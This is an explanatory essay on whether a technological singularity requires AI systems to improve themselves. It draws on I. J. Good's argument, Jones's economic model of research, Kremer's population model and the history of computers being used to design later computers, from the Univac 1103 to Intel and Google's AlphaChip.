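# Does the singularity require AI systems to bootstrap their own improvement?

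## What "singularity" and "bootstrapping" mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machine intelligence improves ever faster and far surpasses human intelligence. Bootstrapping means using the current generation of a technology to build the next, better one. People who expect a singularity often believe that human researchers alone, however many there were, could not bring one about, so AI systems would have to help build their own successors.

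AI systems already bootstrap their own improvement in a modest way. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, pointed out in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, a September 2026 Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, that for years developers have used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. Few people would call those years a singularity, so runaway improvement must require more than bootstrapping.

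### Good's argument of 1965

The argument that links the two comes from the British statistician I. J. Good and began as an aside in his review of D. R. Hartree's textbook on calculating machines. Good (1951) guessed that a machine would probably go from being man's intellectual inferior to being his superior once it "could do its own programming". He then dropped the subject as out of keeping with such a matter-of-fact book. Good was describing a threshold and did not mention runaway improvement.

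Good described runaway improvement in a 1959 lecture at IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. He argued that once people have a good enough machine, they can have it design a better one, and an "explosion" will "clearly" occur. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then scaling it up at much greater expense to that of a baby and then a baby Newton. People would teach this machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

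Later authors mostly quote the version in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It runs to three sentences, which break up into these steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
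4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Step 3 is reasonable. If people designed the first such machine, and the machine is better at design than people are, it should be able to design something better than they did, and so better than itself. This assumes that a better machine is possible. In 1962, Good had allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it more likely than not that there was none.

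Step 4 does not follow from step 3, and Good supports it only with an adverb. For step 4 to follow, the design process has to repeat, with each new machine designing another. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is a mathematical study of how such a process would unfold, calls this repetition implicit in Good's idea. The gains must also not shrink too quickly. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, the second designs one that is 5% better again, and each later gain is half the size of the one before. Every machine designs a better one, as in step 3, yet none is ever as much as 22% better than the first.

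Economists have raised the same objection. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes Good's sentence and argues that an explosion need not follow if new ideas become harder to find, or if a shortage of another input, such as human labour, computing power or data, holds the process back.

### Four senses of "singularity"

Good wrote of an explosion, but the word "singularity" has a separate history and now has at least four meanings. In a blog post, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorts three of them into schools of thought. He rightly objects to writers who conflate the three, because their modest versions support each other but their strong versions tend to conflict. For example, nobody can consistently extrapolate a smooth curve to 2099 and also hold that the future becomes unpredictable long before then.

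The school that Yudkowsky associates with the inventor Ray Kurzweil holds that technological change accelerates because new technology helps produce more technology. In the strong version, the acceleration follows curves smooth enough to forecast when particular inventions, including AI, will arrive. In this view, AI is one product of an acceleration that began centuries before computers. This sense of "singularity" therefore does not require AI to improve AI, although Kurzweil does count computers that help design computers as part of the pattern.

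Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, described the singularity in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) as the point past which existing models of the world stop working, because intelligences greater than human are driving events. His bibliography, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, dates his first use of the idea in print to *Omni* magazine in January 1983. Yudkowsky credits him with coining the term. Vinge pointed to an older remark by the mathematician John von Neumann about accelerating progress and "some essential singularity in the history of the race", but he thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind, not the superhuman intellect that Vinge considered central to the idea.

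Vinge listed four ways to get there:

- computers that become superhumanly intelligent;
- large networks that do so together with their users;
- interfaces so intimate that the people using them count as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was very likely a much easier route than pure AI, so his singularity does not require AI to improve AI either, at least by definition. But in his account of how the singularity might fail to happen, hardware stops improving in the early 2000s because engineers cannot automate the complex design work, and the world ends up with very powerful machines but no runaway growth in intelligence. He evidently believed that some automation of design was needed even to keep computers improving at their existing rate.

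Good's intelligence explosion is the sense that has the requirement built in, since it is driven by machines designing machines. More broadly, though, it requires only that better minds make better minds, and AI is the usual candidate but not the only one. In Yudkowsky's restatement, any technology that improves on human intelligence would be enough. People with brain-computer interfaces, for example, would probably use their augmented minds to design better interfaces. Good himself wrote in 1962 that if machines did hit a ceiling, the main hope of an explosive development would lie with specially bred men and women.

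In mathematics, a singularity of this kind is a finite date at which a quantity becomes infinite. If a quantity takes a year to double, then six months, then three, and so on, it doubles infinitely many times within two years. Such growth need not involve AI. Ord's example is the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 model of population and productivity growth over the past million years, whose equations produced a curve of this type. Ord doubts that anyone working on the subject expects a real quantity to reach infinity. They hope only that such a curve fits some period of growth better than an ordinary exponential does, before some limit takes effect.

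Recent authors use "intelligence explosion" for different senses. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for the mathematician's sense, in which AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, uses it for a chain of AI systems each developing a better one, producing exponential growth. A chain that doubled AI capabilities every year would meet the second definition but not the first. Good's own standard was looser than either. In a note to his 1962 essay, he explains "explosive" as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science".

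*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the singularity as an end state, the intelligence explosion as the process that leads to it, and AI improving itself as the mechanism that drives the process. If that mechanism is part of what "singularity" means, the singularity requires bootstrapping by definition, whatever the evidence shows. Evidence can help answer the question only if the singularity is defined by its outcome, with machine intelligence improving ever faster and far outgrowing ours, regardless of who or what improves it.

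### Recursive self-improvement and self-sustaining acceleration

Bootstrapping in AI is usually called "recursive self-improvement", a phrase that Yudkowsky popularized in the 2000s. The improvement can come from one program that rewrites its own code, which is all that the word "self" leads many readers to picture. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that it can equally come from a whole research operation that includes people, AI agents, automated tests and computing hardware. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that "self" refers only to the structure of the process, in which AI helps with AI research, the research produces better AI, and the better AI helps more.

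Authors disagree about how much of the work AI has to do before the term applies. Ord applies it to everything from humans doing almost all of the work to humans doing none, including cases where the gains soon fade. *When AI builds itself*, which the AI company Anthropic published in June 2026, reserves the term for a system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Anthropic adds that no such system exists yet and that none is inevitable.

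The two senses can appear a month apart in discussion of the same company. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), reporting in May on the research agenda of Anthropic's in-house institute, used "recursive self-improvement" for AI that merely helps speed up AI research, and Anthropic was already seeing signs of that. Two headlines can therefore disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun and both be right, because they use the term in different senses.

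The broad sense is better for asking whether AI help is necessary, because it does not settle in advance how much people contribute. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that almost any technology since the dawn of humanity could count as contributing to its own improvement. They therefore set the phrase aside and build a table of more exact terms.

The loosest of these is the feedback loop, in which a system's outputs later become its inputs. AI has had feedback loops for a long time. Research is *automatable* when AI can, on its own, make technological improvements at least as good as those human researchers make at the same cost. The term describes what AI could do, so laboratories might still employ people for years after research becomes automatable, because new methods spread slowly or the law requires it.

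*Self-sustaining acceleration* is the strongest of the terms that don't involve infinite growth. It means that AI systems are enough to keep progress in AI capabilities speeding up without any growth in outside inputs, chiefly human labour and compute (the computing power that developers use to train models, run them and test research ideas). Acceleration here means that the growth rate itself rises. Growth of 50% every year, on some agreed measure of capabilities, would be rapid but would not count, because the rate is constant.

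Full automation and self-sustaining acceleration can each occur without the other, though Good's step 4 in effect assumes that the first guarantees the second. A laboratory might replace every researcher with an AI system and still see progress slow down, because each new idea takes more extra effort than the latest improvement in AI supplies. Another might keep the same hundred people at work indefinitely and see progress accelerate, because the help they get from AI grows fast enough. The outcome depends on the balance between the gains from better AI and the rising difficulty of further progress. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) concludes that acceleration becomes self-sustaining when that balance tips, rather than at a particular level of intelligence. If that is right, Good was looking for the wrong kind of threshold in 1951, because a machine might do all its own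 programming without setting off such acceleration.

### Three claims

The idea that the singularity needs bootstrapping tends to travel in the company of two other claims, and arguments slide easily between them:

- **AI help is necessary.** Without AI systems contributing to AI research there will be no singularity, because no realistic increase in the number of human researchers would be enough.
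- **AI help is sufficient.** Once AI systems contribute enough to AI research, a runaway follows.
- **The process is slow.** Getting from the first substantial AI help to a singularity takes decades. The rival claim is that it takes months or a few years.

In a 1965 passage, Good claimed that an ultraintelligent machine would be enough to set off an intelligence explosion. He did not argue there that people could not produce one without such machines, and he gave no timetable for what would happen after the first machine was built.

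An imaginary laboratory shows that whether AI help is necessary for runaway progress, whether it is sufficient, and how fast the process would be are separate questions. If each new idea there takes twice as much effort as the last, hiring cannot keep pace, so progress can run away only if AI does much of the research. AI help is then necessary, but it may not be sufficient, because AI researchers face the same rising difficulty. If they overcome it, the process might be over in a year. If new ideas instead stay easy to find, AI researchers are certain to set off a runaway, again within a year. AI help is then sufficient but not necessary, because a large and growing number of human researchers might have done the same. Finally, if every new model needs a chip factory and a power station that take ten years to build, the process is slow whether or not AI help is necessary or sufficient.

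## Whether more human researchers could do it without AI

In the imaginary laboratory, hiring could set off a runaway only if new ideas stayed easy to find. Economists have measured how quickly ideas get harder to find in real industries, and their results are the main support for the claim that AI help is necessary. The argument runs as follows:

1. Ideas get harder to find, so a research workforce of constant size makes slower and slower progress in percentage terms.
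2. Human researchers multiply slowly, and people who work at the same time partly duplicate each other's work.
3. AI researchers can multiply as fast as computing power allows, because a developer can run many copies of one trained system.
4. Therefore only AI researchers can keep progress accelerating.

Nobody disputes that more people can produce more progress. The dispute is over whether they can make the pace keep rising.

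### Jones's equation

The economist Charles Jones introduced an equation in 1995 that makes the argument exact. It describes how research adds to the stock of ideas, and Ord writes it in this form:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

- *A* is the stock of ideas, or the level of technology. In AI it can stand for algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power developers need to reach a given level of capability.
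- *dA/dt* is the speed at which A rises.
- *L* is the number of researchers.
- *δ* is the productivity of each researcher.
- *λ* allows for duplication. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make discoveries twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make them only about 1.4 times as fast, because some of them chase the same ideas and all of them have to coordinate.
- *β* is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If β were 0, a constant workforce could raise A by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, it adds the same absolute amount every year, so the percentage halves each time A doubles.

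Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, g:

g = δ L^λ A^(−β)

Hiring raises this rate, and past success lowers it. Suppose the number of researchers grows at a steady rate n. Then L^λ grows at the rate λn, while A^(−β) shrinks at the rate βg. The growth rate of technology holds steady only when the two cancel out, so that βg = λn, or:

g = λn/β

The growth rate of A tends towards λn/β. If A grows faster than this, ideas get harder to find more quickly than hiring can make up for, and growth slows. If A grows more slowly, hiring more than makes up for the added difficulty, and growth speeds up.

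A larger workforce growing at a steady rate therefore does not bring lasting acceleration. With λ = 1, β = 3 and a workforce that grows by 3% a year, long-run progress is 1% a year. If the workforce doubles overnight and then goes back to growing by 3% a year, progress jumps to 2% a year and starts falling back towards 1%. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, calculates that half of the extra growth would disappear in about 14 years. The decline can be much slower where ideas get harder to find only gradually. With β = 0.2 and the same jump from 1% to 2%, half of the extra growth would take about 200 years to disappear.

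For progress to keep accelerating, the workforce's growth rate, n, would have to keep rising. The workforce would have to double in ten years, for example, then in five, then in two and a half. If the workforce stopped growing, progress would continue at an ever lower percentage rate. Jones shows that if the workforce shrank steadily, the stock of ideas would approach a fixed limit.

All this assumes that β is greater than zero. If β were negative, each discovery would make further proportional gains easier, and a constant human workforce could accelerate progress indefinitely without AI. The argument that AI is necessary therefore depends on whether ideas get harder to find.

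### The evidence on ideas

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared research effort with results across industries, products and firms. Almost everywhere, effort was rising substantially while research productivity fell sharply. Its best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip. That doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

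The same figures give an estimate of β. Chip density grew at a stable rate of about 35% a year for decades. Research effort rose 18-fold over four or five decades, or 6 or 7% a year. If λ is 1, that growth in effort can sustain 35% growth in chip density only if β is about 0.2, the value Jones reports.

Chips are the mildest case. Jones puts β at about 3 for the US economy and at 6 or 7 for corn and soybean yields. These values are rough because economists have trouble deciding who counts as a researcher. Jones suspects that the usual statistics miss a good deal of research, such as the effort of starting a new firm. But β would have to be below zero for a constant human workforce to produce a runaway, and Bloom and colleagues found no such case. Cunningham and colleagues report that studies of software and AI algorithms suggest the same, as long as AI does not speed up the research.

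### How far hiring could go

Jones finds that the world has fewer than 10 million full-time researchers across all fields. Their number has grown by about 3% a year since the early 1990s. In the United States, growth slowed from 3.4% a year before 2003 to 2.1% afterwards. Population growth is slowing too, and birth rates in high-income countries as a group are already too low to keep their populations constant.

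There is still plenty of unused talent. Only one or two people in every thousand do research, and in 2016 women still made up less than 12% of inventors in the United States. As China, India and other countries develop, Jones can imagine the number of researchers rising by a factor of three or even seven. But the world can draw on this unused talent only once. Jones estimates that three times as many researchers would eventually make people about 1.4 times as rich as they would otherwise have been, and seven times as many about 1.9 times as rich.

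AI companies have expanded much faster than research in general. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at the leading ones grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. A single industry can sustain this for a while by hiring people away from other work, but not for long. Suppose 100,000 people work on AI research and their number doubles every year. Within seven years they would outnumber today's researchers in all fields combined, and in about 16 years they would outnumber the world's population of 8 billion. Even during those 16 years, the workforce would grow at a steady rate, so progress would settle at a constant percentage rate.

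The limit on human numbers rules out endless acceleration, but it rules out an enormous total improvement only if ideas get harder to find fairly quickly. Along a path of steady growth, A rises by the workforce's growth factor raised to the power λ/β. Going from 100,000 researchers to 8 billion is an 80,000-fold increase. If λ is 1 and β is 3, technology improves about 43-fold. If β is instead 0.2, as with computer chips, it improves by a factor of more than 10^24.

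### What copying adds

In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of the non-profit Forethought Research suggests that the people behind the biggest innovations in AI may number only in the "double digits". An AI system that could do the work of a top researcher would remove the limit on their number, because a company could run thousands or millions of copies. It takes more than twenty years to raise and educate a human researcher, whereas another copy of a trained system needs only chips to run on.

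Still, fast copying is not enough to produce acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If the number of AI systems doing research grew in step with the chips, n would be very high but steady, and Jones's result would apply to them just as it does to people. AI systems might also duplicate each other's work more than people do, since copies of one system are likely to have similar ideas.

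AI researchers could enlarge their own workforce by making discoveries, which human researchers cannot do. A more efficient algorithm lets the same chips run more copies, so progress in A raises L. The copying premise is usually stated in terms of speed, but the argument depends on this link from ideas back to researchers. Human history offers a test of whether such a link can produce acceleration, because discoveries once increased the number of human researchers too.

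### The human precedent

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) models world population over the past million years from two assumptions. The first is that a larger population contains more people who are lucky or clever enough to invent something. Since everyone can use an invention, technology grows at a rate proportional to the number of people. The second is that technology limits how many people the land can feed, and population quickly rises to that limit.

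More people then produce more technology, which feeds more people, who produce still more technology. Population should grow at a rate proportional to its own size, so that a population twice as large grows twice as fast. The historical estimates that Kremer collected fit this roughly until the 1960s:

| Year | World population | Average growth per year until the next estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.06% |
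| 1650 | 545 million | 0.23% |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% |

Estimates of ancient populations are little better than guesses, but the rise in the growth rate is too large to be a measurement error. Kremer also compared societies that had no technological contact with one another. Those that started with more people later had faster growth in technology and population.

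Kremer's loop could continue even if ideas get harder to find. In one version of his model, each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, which is Jones's equation with β = 1. Doubling the population then raises its growth rate by about 60% instead of 100%, so growth still accelerates. Growth settles at Jones's steady rate of λn/β only when technology does not affect how fast the number of researchers grows.

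More than thirty years earlier, Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, had fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. They reasoned that people, unlike fruit flies in a bottle, can communicate and cooperate, so that a larger population might be better at overcoming natural limits. Their formula, where t is the date in years, is:

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

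The formula matched the estimates with a typical error of about 7%. As t approaches 2026.87, which is Friday, 13 November 2026, the divisor approaches zero and the population approaches infinity. The three engineers put the uncertainty at five and a half years either way, and joked that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but "be squeezed to death". According to UIAA's *Ingenious* (2020), an article for University of Illinois alumni, the formula was tongue-in-cheek and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

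The formula gives a world population of about 1.7 trillion on 7 October 2026, 37 days before the doomsday date. The loop broke in the 1960s, when population growth peaked at about 2% a year and then began to fall. For the formula to hold, growth had to keep rising, to 2.7% by 1990. The break took a long time to show in the total because population had been above the formula's curve. Brad Willms pointed out in a talk, *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, that it was still above the curve in 1994.

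The loop broke because better technology no longer led to more people, though more people still produced more technology. Kremer's explanation is that population takes time to catch up with technology, so people gradually get richer. Beyond a certain income, population growth declines as people get richer still. In *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019), the blogger Scott Alexander suggested that AI might restart the loop by turning money into researchers.

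Even if birth rates had stayed high, biology would have stopped the process before the final date. Under the formula, each doubling of the population takes about half the time remaining until that date. From about 1987, the population would have had to double in less than 20 years, before newborns could grow up to become researchers. By the summer of 2025, it would have had to double in less than the nine months a pregnancy takes.

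Kremer's loop kept progress accelerating for thousands of years without AI, which is evidence against the broadest version of the necessity claim. To do so again, people would need a way to turn better technology into more researchers. They once did this slowly by having children, but that no longer works in rich countries.

### Objections

#### People and computing power have brought AI this far

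AI has advanced very quickly, and for most of that time people did nearly all the research. Cunningham and colleagues note that the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, an improvement of about two and a half times a year. A defender of human research might argue that more of it would be enough to bring about a singularity.

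The reply is that the inputs were growing just as quickly. Under Jones's equation, a field whose staff grows two- to threefold a year and whose stock of chips grows 3.3-fold should make rapid progress, but that progress will slow once the inputs stop growing so fast. Ten more years at 3.3-fold would multiply the stock of chips by about 150,000, and shortages of electricity or money could end the expansion well before then. Cunningham and colleagues add that progress in algorithms has depended on growth in computing power, so a shortage of chips would probably slow algorithmic progress too.

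This reply is a convincing argument against lasting acceleration, but a weaker one against the possibility that growing numbers of researchers and chips could make machines far more intelligent than humans before that growth ends.

AI could also sustain an acceleration without doing any research. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which more capable AI raises economic output, the extra output pays for more computing power, and the extra computing power makes AI more capable. If this loop were strong enough, it could keep AI accelerating even if every AI researcher were human. AI would still contribute to its own improvement, but by earning money. Cunningham and colleagues expect such economic loops to be slower than the loop in which AI does AI research.

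#### A method that people can extend

The philosopher David Chalmers raised a different difficulty in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). For the step from human-level AI to more intelligent AI, he assumes only that developers reach human level by an extendible method, meaning one they can readily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but parents cannot extend that method to produce ever cleverer children. Training larger models on more computing power has been extendible so far. Good's 1962 plan, in which people scale up a machine from a lizard to a baby Newton, also relies on an extendible method.

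If Chalmers is right, human engineers could build the first AI systems more intelligent than themselves without help from AI. He brings in AI designers for the next stage, from somewhat superhuman intelligence to intelligence far beyond ours. There he relies on his proportionality thesis, quoted in Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), that an increase in the intelligence of certain systems yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. Chalmers's argument therefore supports the view that AI helps produce a runaway, but it does not show that the help is necessary. An extendible method might take people the whole way, unless it stops working or becomes too expensive.

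#### Better brains and copied brains

Vinge and Good both thought that improved human minds might take the place of AI. Jones's analysis of education suggests why this would be difficult. If each year of schooling makes a researcher about 5% more productive, twenty years of schooling might have the same effect as doubling the size of the workforce. This gain happens only once, because the next generation has to start from the beginning. For education to produce lasting growth, a child whose parents knew twice as much would have to learn twice as much per hour, and Jones finds essentially no evidence for this.

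A drug or an implant that made every researcher twice as productive would likewise provide a single gain, unless the improved researchers used their abilities to design something better, and their successors did the same. No such cycle has happened before. Yudkowsky points out that agriculture, science and computers have never let people reinvest their gains in larger brains or faster neurons. Genetic improvement would also have to wait for each generation to grow up. Brain implants might avoid that delay, which makes them the more plausible route to a fast runaway in human intelligence, though they would need to keep producing large gains.

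Brain emulation means scanning a human brain and running it as software. It would solve the shortage of researchers, because anyone with enough computers could copy a good one. Yudkowsky describes a 1998 model by the economist Robin Hanson in which computers running emulations can freely substitute for skilled workers. Hanson's equations imply a world economy that doubles within months. The model includes no one more intelligent than people are now, so by itself it describes an explosion of economic growth rather than of intelligence.

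Emulation would let people reach that point without working out how to design an intelligent machine. But emulated researchers would be software running on chips, and better technology would let more of them run. In Jones's equation, they would have the same role as AI researchers. They would count as an alternative to AI only if "AI" excludes minds that engineers copied instead of designing.

### Which singularity needs AI

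The claim that a singularity requires AI systems to improve themselves is true of Good's intelligence explosion almost by definition, because Good described machines designing better machines. The exception is an explosion among improved human minds, which he and Yudkowsky both allowed for. The claim is false of the long acceleration of technology that Yudkowsky associates with Kurzweil, since Kremer's loop ran for most of history without computers.

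Vinge's singularity needs only intelligence greater than ours, and it is unproven that reaching it requires AI systems to bootstrap their own improvement. Human engineers with an extendible method and enough chips might reach it, and the limit on the number of researchers does not rule this out.

The claim is most defensible if "singularity" means that machine intelligence improves ever faster until it far exceeds ours. If ideas keep getting harder to find, human researchers cannot sustain that, because their numbers would have to grow at an ever-increasing rate, and better technology no longer leads to more people. Something that technology can multiply has to do the research or, in the economic loop, pay for it. AI is the only candidate now in use, although emulated brains could do the same.

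## Computers built by earlier computers

People usually cite the computer industry as the precedent for AI that builds better AI. Since the 1950s, engineers have used each generation of computers to help design the next, and they could not have designed today's chips any other way. This bootstrapping has not produced runaway improvement.

### The first tasks handed over

Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. A team at Remington Rand Univac in Minnesota, which included Seymour Cray, later famous for his supercomputers, was one of the first to pass some of this work to a machine. In *A Progress Report on Computer Applications in Computer Design*, Cray and Kisch (1954) described using a Univac 1103 to help design other computers. The date is approximate, and the VIP Club (2009), an association of Univac veterans, puts the paper in the mid-1950s.

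The new computers consisted of standard magnetic switches. For each switch, an engineer wrote an equation describing which other switches fed signals into it, so a whole computer took several hundred to several thousand equations. The engineers typed these onto paper tape and fed them to the 1103, which did three jobs:

1. **Checking.** The 1103 looked for equations that broke the rules of the hardware. A switch could take at most four "or" inputs, for example, and signals that had to combine had to arrive at the same moment. Checking several thousand equations by hand took several weeks, and the 1103 usually finished in several hours.
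2. **Simulation.** An engineer marked on squared paper which buttons he would press on the new computer's control panel. The 1103 solved all the equations for each tick of the clock and printed a picture of the panel, with a 1 for every lamp that would be lit and a 0 for every lamp that would be dark.
3. **Placement and wiring.** The 1103 decided which chassis each switch should go in, so as to keep the wires short, and printed several hundred pages of wiring instructions within a few hours.

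People still had to invent the logic, which took weeks or months, and Cray and Kisch had made no serious attempt to automate that step. But the rest of the work now went so quickly that engineers could complete several rival designs and compare them.

IBM turned to automation because it was short of people. Snyder (1956), in *Stretch Automation of Design*, a confidential memo about the company's planned Stretch supercomputer, warned that the supply of experienced engineers was limited and that the old methods would put the schedule in doubt. Kloomok, Case and Graff (1958), in *The Recording, Checking, and Printing of Logic Diagrams*, observed that developing a computer took more and more routine work relative to creative engineering.

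Case and colleagues, in *Design Automation in IBM*, a company history from 1981, traced what followed over three generations of circuit technology:

| Typical large computer | Logic circuits in its processor | Computers that ran the design programs included |
|---|---|---|
| IBM 7094 II | 9,000 | IBM 704 and 705 |
| IBM 3033 | 90,000 | IBM 7094 |
| IBM 3081 | 460,000 | IBM System/370 |

The 7094 came out of the first generation and then ran design programs for the second. The 3033 belonged to the System/370 family, which ran design programs for the third. Case and colleagues credit the industry's growth to using computers to design computers.

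The engineers sometimes disliked the change. The programs rejected names that differed in trivial ways, which a person would have matched without thinking. The programs' diagrams took several years to look as good as a draftsman's. IBM made the early systems workable by letting engineers overrule a program's choice of wire or connection.

By the 1980s, programs were also doing some of the work that Cray and Kisch had left to people. *EDA in IBM* (Darringer, Davidson and colleagues, 2000) describes a logic synthesis system, which turns a description of what a circuit should do into an arrangement of gates that does it. IBM began developing the system in 1979 and used it in production in 1982. Its developers decided that its designs only had to meet the same requirements for speed, size and ease of testing as human designs. They did not require the best possible design, because human designers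 did not find it either.

### Intel starts again by hand

The first microprocessor, Intel's 4004 of 1971, owed little to earlier computers. According to *Chip Hall of Fame* (Cass, 2018), the engineer Federico Faggin had less than six months to design the 2,300-transistor chip and three companion chips, with no support staff and none of the design tools that other companies owned. Technologizer's *4004!* (2011) describes how draftsmen drew each layer of the chip on paper. Workers then cut an enlarged copy out of a masking film called Rubylith, and a camera shrank the copy to the size of the chip.

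Better methods already existed elsewhere. Fairchild, another chip maker, was designing custom chips on an IBM mainframe in 1967, according to the Computer History Museum's *Designing Integrated Circuits*. But a few talented people could still design a chip with 2,300 transistors without such help.

They could not have managed for much longer. At a conference in 1979, Lattin (1979), in *VLSI Design Methodology*, estimated that a chip with 100,000 transistors would take 60 man-years of work by Intel's existing methods. He expected chips of that size by 1982. Gelsinger, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2016), in *Coping with the Complexity of Microprocessor Design at Intel*, describe how the company kept up:

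- **8087 (a companion chip for arithmetic).** In 1978, engineers wrote a Fortran program that imitated the chip's logic, and used it to test the instructions stored on the chip.
- **286 (1982).** They wrote the imitation first and translated it into circuit diagrams by hand.
- **386 (1985).** Programs worked out much of the control logic and laid it out on the chip.
- **486 (1989).** Intel set out to have programs turn a description of the chip's behaviour into a finished layout, with no hand-drawn circuit diagrams in between.

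One of the programs that laid out the 386 used simulated annealing, which starts from some arrangement of the parts and makes random changes. It keeps the changes that improve the layout and, early on, some that make it worse, to avoid getting stuck with a mediocre arrangement. Intel ran the program on an IBM 3081, so the series of computers designed with earlier ones continued from the IBM 704 to the personal computer.

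Gelsinger and colleagues write that Intel could not have achieved this growth by hiring ever more design engineers. When the company planned the 486, there were doubts about whether it could afford, find, train and manage a team much larger than the hundred or so people who eventually designed it. At the rate Lattin gave in 1979, the chip's 1.2 million transistors would have taken those hundred people about seven years. The real saving in time was probably smaller, because part of the 486 was repetitive memory, which is easier to lay out.

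Intel's engineers automated whichever task had become most painful, starting with layout and working up towards the overall plan of the chip. At each level, they usually had software to check designs long before they had software to create them. In *Designing for Success*, Spirakis (1999) reported that Intel used more than 100 software tools to design each microprocessor, but warned that the complexity of chips was growing more than twice as fast as the industry's ability to build them.

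### AlphaChip

Google's AlphaChip brought modern AI to layout, the level where Intel had begun. It decides where to put a chip's macros, which are large ready-made blocks such as memories. It learns by trying many arrangements, receiving a score for each, and adjusting itself to score higher. Google used AlphaChip in designing its Tensor Processing Units, the chips on which it runs AI models, so an AI system helped design hardware for later AI systems.

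Researchers disagree about how much the method helped. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, who developed it, call its layouts "superhuman" in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) and report that Google's parent company, Alphabet, has used it in state-of-the-art chips. Igor Markov, a specialist in design automation, thinks the method is worse than what it was supposed to replace. In *The False Dawn* (2023), he writes that two independent evaluations found that it lagged behind human designers, commercial software and simulated annealing, the technique Intel had used on the 386. He adds that Google's 2021 paper in *Nature* withheld most of the inputs needed to reproduce its results.

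In a statement reported in Communications of the ACM, the developers Goldie and Mirhoseini replied that one group of critics had not pre-trained the program, so it had no practice before the test. They also objected that the group had compared it with rival tools that did not exist in 2020. This is a fair objection to the test, but Google could have answered it by publishing a better test. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told the magazine that nobody can say Google's claims are wrong, but that nobody outside the company has been able to verify them.

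The dispute remains unresolved in 2026. The designs in the *Nature* paper are proprietary, and Google has not released results for public test cases. The method's main developers have built a new company, Ricursive, around its ideas. Even if Google is right about everything, AlphaChip is weak evidence that AI has changed how fast computers improve, because it does only one step of layout and ordinary software has done similar work since the 1980s.

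### Whether the pace quickened

Ray Kurzweil believes that using computers to design new computers accelerates progress. In *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, he writes that people designed the first computers on paper, while existing computers worked out many of the details of later ones. In a talk published by Edge, he estimated that designers set some high-level parameters and machines then compute "twelve levels of intermediate design". He sees this as one case of the general acceleration of technology.

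Kurzweil's evidence in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) is a chart of 49 calculators and computers. He reports that the computing speed a given sum of money could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

Computer-aided design cannot explain all of this pattern. The first change of pace came in about 1950, before Cray and Kisch had programmed the 1103 to check anything. Kurzweil himself mentions another cause, that people invest more in a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. Bloom and colleagues found that research effort on chips grew 18-fold from the early 1970s, which would have raised the pace even without better design tools.

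Intel's figures are a more direct test, because its engineers went from drawing chips by hand to generating much of the layout automatically within about two decades. The number of transistors on Intel's processors rose 58-fold from the 4004 in 1971 to the 286 in 1982, then 23-fold over the next eleven years, from the 286 to the Pentium. The doubling time therefore lengthened from about 1.9 years to 2.4 years during the period when automation advanced most. Growth in clock speed slowed even more, from a 111-fold rise in the first period to a fivefold rise in the second.

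These figures cover one company's main products and depend on manufacturing as much as on design. Growth might have slowed much more without the new tools, but the figures don't support the idea that progress speeds up whenever machines take over more of the design work.

The computer scientist and novelist Ramez Naam uses Intel as a counterexample to a sudden runaway. Intel's thousands of employees and their computers could together do things that no single person could. For decades, the employees used this combined intelligence to make better computers, some of which they then used themselves. This led to steady exponential growth but no runaway. Intel needed the computers just to keep up its usual pace, so they look necessary for that growth but not sufficient for a runaway.

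*The Curve of Capability*, a 2010 essay on the discussion site LessWrong, offers an explanation for this steadiness. It claims that designing each new generation of computers in the same amount of time takes twice as much computing power as designing the last. Each generation is also twice as fast, so the harder design problem uses up the gain in speed.

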